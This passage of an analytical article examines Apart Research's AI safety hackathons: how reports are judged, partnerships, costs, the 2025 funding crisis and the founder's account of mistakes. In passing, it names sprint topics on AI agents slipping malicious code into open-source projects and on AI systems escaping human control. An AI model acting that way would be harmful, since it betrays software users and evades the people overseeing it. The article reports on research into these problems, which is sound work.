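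Kran replied that academic publishing is "underrated" as a way to develop research, because it imposes deadlines and makes people finish something. A team that aims for a conference also ends up with a preprint, public code, a website and a talk or poster, which are useful even if few people read the paper. He said the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality of what teams managed in a weekend.

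Foote's project supports Kran on the value of finishing. A team that stops on Sunday evening doesn't have to find out whether a simple lookup table does just as well. But the most important correction came from Nanda's comments as a judge, before any academic review, and people read about the "an" neuron without a conference. Expert criticism and a reason to keep working are probably what helps, and a conference deadline is one way to get both. Kran's answer also doesn't address Araujo's main worry, because what people can do in 48 hours may be surprising even if most of it isn't worth publishing.

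When asked in early 2024 how its plans might fail, Apart Research listed a lack of "research taste" (a sense of which questions are worth working on). Participants and fellows might spend too much time on fruitless research, and Apart itself might choose topics that were unimportant or even harmful. To guard against this, it planned to rely on mentors, outside advisers and peer review.

Peer review is the weakest of these, because reviewers can confirm that a study is sound and new without asking whether it makes AI any safer. Mentors are better placed to stop a bad project early, but they are scarce. By 2026, Apart Research said that project managers provided most of the support for its own fellowship teams, with only light involvement from experts, so that a shortage of mentors wouldn't limit the programme. This lets Apart take more teams, but it loses some of the protection it had been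 counting on. In the Partnered Fellowships, an expert chooses the question, which avoids the problem but gives participants less practice at choosing one themselves.

### Judging 234 reports

Selecting people on their work also requires someone to read it. In November 2022, Nanda and Kran had 25 entries to judge and 1,085 participant ratings to help them. The AI Incident Response Sprint of September 2026 had 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Tim Schipper, one of the judges, described the judging in *Eight reports, one bar* (2026).

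Apart gave Schipper eight reports and suggested spending 20 to 30 minutes on each, including written feedback. At that rate, reviewing every entry once would take 78 to 117 hours, split among about 30 judges with eight reports each. A judge can see in half an hour whether a report makes sense, but hardly has time to run the team's code or check its results. Even in December 2022, with only 11 entries, the judges praised a project in their published comments without mentioning a serious flaw in it.

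Judges score each report from 1 to 5 on potential impact, quality of work and clarity of writing. Apart defines a 3 as "solid hackathon work" and expects no more than about 5–10% of projects to get a 5 on each measure. Schipper thought this review system was better than most because judges can check their scores against a stated standard. Schipper gave no 5s and thought that two of the eight reports "stood up properly", which is roughly the highest share of projects that Apart invites to the Studio.

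Schipper worried about becoming more lenient over a long evening and wrote a short script to check. The average score for clarity had risen from 2.50 in the first four reports to 3.25 in the last four, while impact had risen by 0.50 and quality by 0.25. With so few reports, the later ones may just have been better. But Schipper reread the first four and found that two had been marked too harshly.

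If Apart uses these scores to choose teams for the Studio, a half-point difference could determine which teams get months of support, and a team's chances would depend partly on the order in which a judge read the reports. A second judge for every report would help, but Apart would need about 60 judges for a sprint of this size.

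## What Apart changed, and what Kran says went wrong

Apart's early sprints received far fewer than 234 entries. In early 2024, Apart Research told funders that its sprints on interpretability, evaluations, governance and benchmarks had each drawn between 60 and just over 150 participants. It wanted to bring in another 1,000 people within six months, half the time it had taken to reach the first 1,000.

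### Partners with a question and a budget

In 2023, Apart Research asked donors for $50,000 to run five sprints on topics from its list. Kran later wrote that Apart had found AI safety organisations to run further events with, and was using the donations to cover the shortfall on events its partners hadn't fully funded. By early 2024, individual sponsorships and contracts were each bringing in between $1,000 and $20,000.

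Besides providing money, partners reduced Apart's need to guess which topics mattered, since an organisation that pays for a weekend of work on a question presumably wants the answer. By November 2025, Apart was selling partners hackathons, fellowships or both, through which they could meet promising people without running their own programmes. The interpretability company Goodfire got participants to try out its tools, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, found potential students.

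The questions have also become narrower. The December 2022 sprint was about testing AI systems in general. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11–13 December, is about how responders can tell whether a person is steering an AI agent that does something harmful, such as slipping malicious code into an open-source project. The co-organiser, Abarian, a security lab working on early warnings of AI systems escaping human control, will invite top teams to interviews. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge*, a January 2026 sprint, offered winners interviews for a job at Lucid Computing and a fellowship at MIRI, an AI safety research institute.

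BlueDot and the Cooperative AI Foundation have both come back for a second sprint, so partners seem to find the sprints useful. But partners mostly pay for the events they want, and Apart also has to pay its staff between events. Kran said in 2025 that Apart's purpose was to explore neglected research areas, which are the least likely to have a sponsor.

### More work after the weekend, and a quiet server

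Kran wrote in his 2025 forum answer that most of Apart's labour hours went into the lab and the research accelerator, which support work after a sprint. Few weekend reports develop further without that help. Apart Research says its number of fellows grew from 17 to 35 between the first and third quarters of 2024. Its total of peer-reviewed papers rose from 13 late that year to 22 by mid-2025.

Kran thought this had made Apart less visible on LessWrong, where important funders might have noticed it. Outsiders saw the hackathons and concluded that Apart "just does hackathons", though most of its staff worked on other things.

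Kran also wrote in a forum comment that an explicit goal for the hackathon server, Apart's online community, was to have little or no interaction between events, because people should be out "doing direct work". They could join Apart's lab or carry on elsewhere, but he didn't want them to get addicted to the server. He suggested judging a community by how much people do with the information they pick up there rather than how long they stay.

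This is sensible for someone who already has a next step. But most teams don't get into the Studio, and a beginner on one of them may go home on Sunday with nobody to talk to about AI safety. Some local groups, such as the one in Bogotá, give beginners people to talk to. An active server would also have been an easy way to find out what former participants were doing, which Apart has struggled to track. Kran gave no evidence that the quiet server led people to do more.

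### Bigger events and regional ones

The largest change in scale came in November 2025, when Apart and BlueDot ran a sprint with over 1,000 participants, 15 local groups and more than $20,000 in prizes from sponsors. Apart thought a hackathon could take two or three times as many people with minimal extra investment, which is true of the talks and the submission platform but much less true of judging.

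After its fundraising appeal in mid-2025, Apart also promised more frequent sprints, telling a supporter that it was expanding its sprints team and planning quarterly research workshops. At first the pace didn't pick up. Apart ran five hackathons between June and November, about one a month, which was slightly below its average since 2022. By April 2026, *AIxBio Hackathon* (Alaa, 2026) gave the total as more than 55 events, up from 45 in November, which would be about two a month.

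That April event was on biosecurity, with BlueDot and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub as partners. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams of researchers, engineers and biosecurity practitioners. The subject suits Apart's aim of recruiting experienced people from other sciences, who can bring knowledge that most AI researchers lack.

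With the Global South sprint of June 2026, Apart tried to fix a different problem, the concentration of AI safety work in a few rich cities. Apart had hosted sites in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya by early 2024, but this time it organised the whole event with collaborators in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as building local communities that could produce meaningful research outside the usual hubs. The sprint also had regional rankings, and Gelves reports that Colombian teams took the top three places in Latin America. The turnout shows that Apart could find people in these regions, but six months is too soon to tell whether the communities will last.

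Prizes in 2026 have ranged from $2,000 in January to $8,000 for the December sprint, where every participant also gets $500 in credits on a sponsor's AI platform. Apart now also pays anyone who refers a prize winner the same amount as the winner, which gives people a reason to invite the most capable person they know. Apart hasn't published evidence that bigger prizes lead to better research.

### A safety track inside someone else's hackathon

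Yixiong's student group at Georgia Tech looked for new people differently, by running its safety track as part of AI ATL, a general AI hackathon on campus with about 350 participants. Apart gave a workshop on building and testing AI agents, and METR and the Center for AI Safety gave talks. About 30 people attended each session.

Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track, but Yixiong considered only six of the projects solid and relevant. Because teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, many of the others were probably aiming for a different prize. Yixiong estimated that about 100 people had engaged with AI safety a little and that 20 had engaged with it more seriously.

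Those 20 are about 6% of the people in the building. The share is far higher at an Apart sprint because everyone who signs up already knows it's about AI safety. The Georgia Tech track reached people who would never have signed up for a sprint, and most of the six solid projects came from newcomers to the field.

The main difficulty was running the track inside a hackathon organised by other people. Yixiong wrote that the organisers never really tried to understand the track, though there were probably faults on both sides. Participants didn't read long instructions or check announcements online, wanted to use tools they already knew, and complained that talks cut into their working time. Yixiong thought a stronger presence at the venue, starting with a table at check-in, could have doubled the number of solid entries. One of the group's two ideas for the future was to become a local site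 for Apart's own hackathons.

### What a sprint costs

Estimates of a sprint's cost vary by a factor of three. The highest comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, which recommended two early grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. The other figures in the table are Apart's. The 2023 cost per participant is based on an assumed 69 people per event, the average for Apart's first 13 sprints.

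| Date | What the money was for | Per event | Per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early grants | Four hackathons for $130,050 | $32,500 | not given |
| 2023 | Five hackathons for $50,000 | $10,000 | about $145 |
| Late 2024 | One sprint participant | not given | "as little as $30" |
| Mid-2025 | Three sprints for $50,000, or three participants for $200 | $16,700 | $67 |
| November 2025 | One hackathon for 300+ people | $12,500 | about $42 |

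The 2023 request was low because it covered only part of the work. Of the $50,000, $35,000 would pay a project manager for six months, $10,000 would go on prizes and $5,000 on everything else. Kran and his colleagues also worked on the events, and Apart was already getting a separate grant towards its general operations.

The later fall in cost per person is more believable because events had grown. Sponsors also cover a lot that isn't included in the cash price. At $400 a team, free computing for 100 teams would be worth $40,000, more than three times what Apart said an event cost in November 2025.

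Helping people after the weekend is much more expensive. In late 2024, Apart put the average direct cost of a fellow at about $3,000. A year later it was asking for $5,000 for a Fellowship place and $1,000 for a Studio place. The increase may come from counting more staff time, since the later figure explicitly includes support from the core team. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship, so Apart funds about two and a half Studio places for each fellow. That brings the cost to about $7,500 per fellow, before counting the sprint.

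Figures such as $30 a participant are close to marginal costs, meaning the cost of adding one more person to an existing hackathon. Online, that cost is very low because the speakers, starter code and submission platform are already there. But the people who organise all of that need a salary whether 50 or 500 people come.

Most of Apart's 2025 budget was for fixed costs. It wanted $954,800 for a year, of which $691,200, nearly three quarters, was for eight full-time staff. Another $156,000 was for travel and direct programme expenses, and $107,600 was for overheads such as software, office rent and accounting.

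In the same appeal, Apart told donors that $100,000 would make four peer-reviewed papers possible, or $25,000 each. It planned to publish 10–15 papers that year. If it also ran 12 sprints at its own price of $16,700 each, it would have about $755,000 left, or $50,000–75,000 per paper. This comparison is a bit unfair to Apart, since its staff also help people who never publish. Still, a small donation can cheaply fund an extra place only while other funders pay the salaries, and in 2025 Apart nearly lost that funding.

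### The money runs short

Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months. Apart Research (2025) named the sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. That money was due to run out in June 2025.

Kran had been confident of getting another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety projects, because Apart had exceeded its goals for the last one. LTFF rejected the application. Kran said that the assessor had ranked it second among all those they were handling, but that LTFF was short of money and the request was too big.

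Open Philanthropy was still giving, but less than Kran had hoped. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, a copy of the funder's grant record, lists $161,280 in January 2025 for monthly hackathons. The grant was about a quarter of Apart's income for the year, and the hackathons took up less of the staff's time than the rest of Apart's work. Kran said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, but money for bringing new people into the field came mostly from three funders, one of which had just said no.

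So Apart asked the public for the $954,800, with about three weeks to raise it. It said that $238,700 would keep research and events going for three months, but that with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and stop all its programmes.

The appeal started slowly. At one point its page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, showed $346 from ten people, and Apart would get nothing from the site unless the total reached $10,000. Gavin Leech, who has Manifund money to give to projects, offered $4,500. Apart was also collecting money elsewhere and doesn't seem to have published a final total. Apart survived, but in November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in its budget and the same as in early 2024.

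Kran was also handing over the leadership around this time. Apart told a supporter that Kran had become chairman and interim CEO, mainly to find his replacement, while he built Seldon as a for-profit "sister organization". Some donors may have hesitated to fund a rescue while the founder was moving on. Kran didn't mention this in his explanation of the shortfall.

### Kran's list of mistakes

The first mistakes Kran described were in forecasting. Funding had grown in 2023 and again in 2024, and Apart had planned for that growth to continue. He thought Apart might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It had also treated its earlier success with funders as a sign of what they would do next, hadn't kept track of which foundations were short of money, and had assumed that funding would increase as AI became more powerful.

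He partly defended the growth, writing that AI was moving fast and that Apart hadn't grown by more than 50% over the previous year's budget. The figures support this, since $954,800 is 40% more than $680,000. But 40% is a lot when most of the money goes on salaries, because an organisation can't shrink quickly without losing people.

His other regrets were about communication. Apart tended to learn of funders' doubts only after the funders had decided, too late to answer them, and he thought more time in San Francisco and London would have helped. This is an awkward lesson for an organisation that works remotely so that people anywhere can take part. Kran also wished Apart had publicised its results more among people interested in AI safety and effective altruism, used more personal stories in applications, and approached donors outside the field. He expected that last step to take about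 two years.

Kran wrote that Apart had "acted as well as we could" and called launching the appeal earlier "a minor point". It seems more than minor, because raising $954,800 in three weeks meant finding about $45,000 a day. He blamed the late start largely on slow replies from funders, which he said were normal in the field, but normal delays are a good reason to start early. The donor whose question he was answering had also asked why Apart had no cash reserve, and Kran's long reply never directly explained why.

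### What a rejection means

Kran argued that people in AI safety pay too much attention to whether funders are excited about a project. He pointed out that many early investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon, and that grantmakers repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó, whose research led to mRNA vaccines. These examples prove only that funders can be badly wrong. Funders also reject many bad projects, which are mostly forgotten.

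His more practical argument, that grantmakers had too few staff to look closely at each application, is better. He said they were usually quite excited when they had time for a longer conversation. If his account of LTFF is right, its refusal is almost no evidence against Apart's work. Open Philanthropy's position is harder to interpret, and Kran himself found its lack of support for Apart's growth difficult to explain.

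One commenter in the forum thread wondered if a major funder had pulled out and scared off the rest. Kran replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't withdrawn any funding. Another commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy preferred to fund people further along in their careers, which would fit Kran's complaint that outsiders mistook Apart for an undergraduate programme.

Leech compared Apart with four other groups that introduce people to AI safety, including BlueDot, and noted that three of them also struggled to get institutional funding. That suggests Apart's funding trouble came partly from the kind of work it does and not only from its planning. Leech liked Apart's results and openness, but was less sure how much support it had from established researchers. Leech also wondered if the target of nearly $1 million put people off by making their own donations look tiny.

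### Running out of new ideas

Kran's list has nothing about the hackathons themselves. The main worry about the format is one Apart raised in the appeal, where it named "diminishing returns on novelty" as a way its work could fail. A beginner with 48 hours will often try the most obvious idea, and after dozens of sprints someone may well have tried it already. Very large events make this worse, since 200 teams with the same reading list are likely to overlap.

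Apart responded by staying in touch with AI companies and safety organisations and moving quickly to new or neglected topics. Its 2026 sprints on biosecurity and on tracing who controls an AI agent follow this approach, and narrow questions from partners should help too. Nobody has measured whether this works. Apart could check by asking judges to mark which ideas are new and comparing the share each year, but originality isn't one of the three things its judges currently score.
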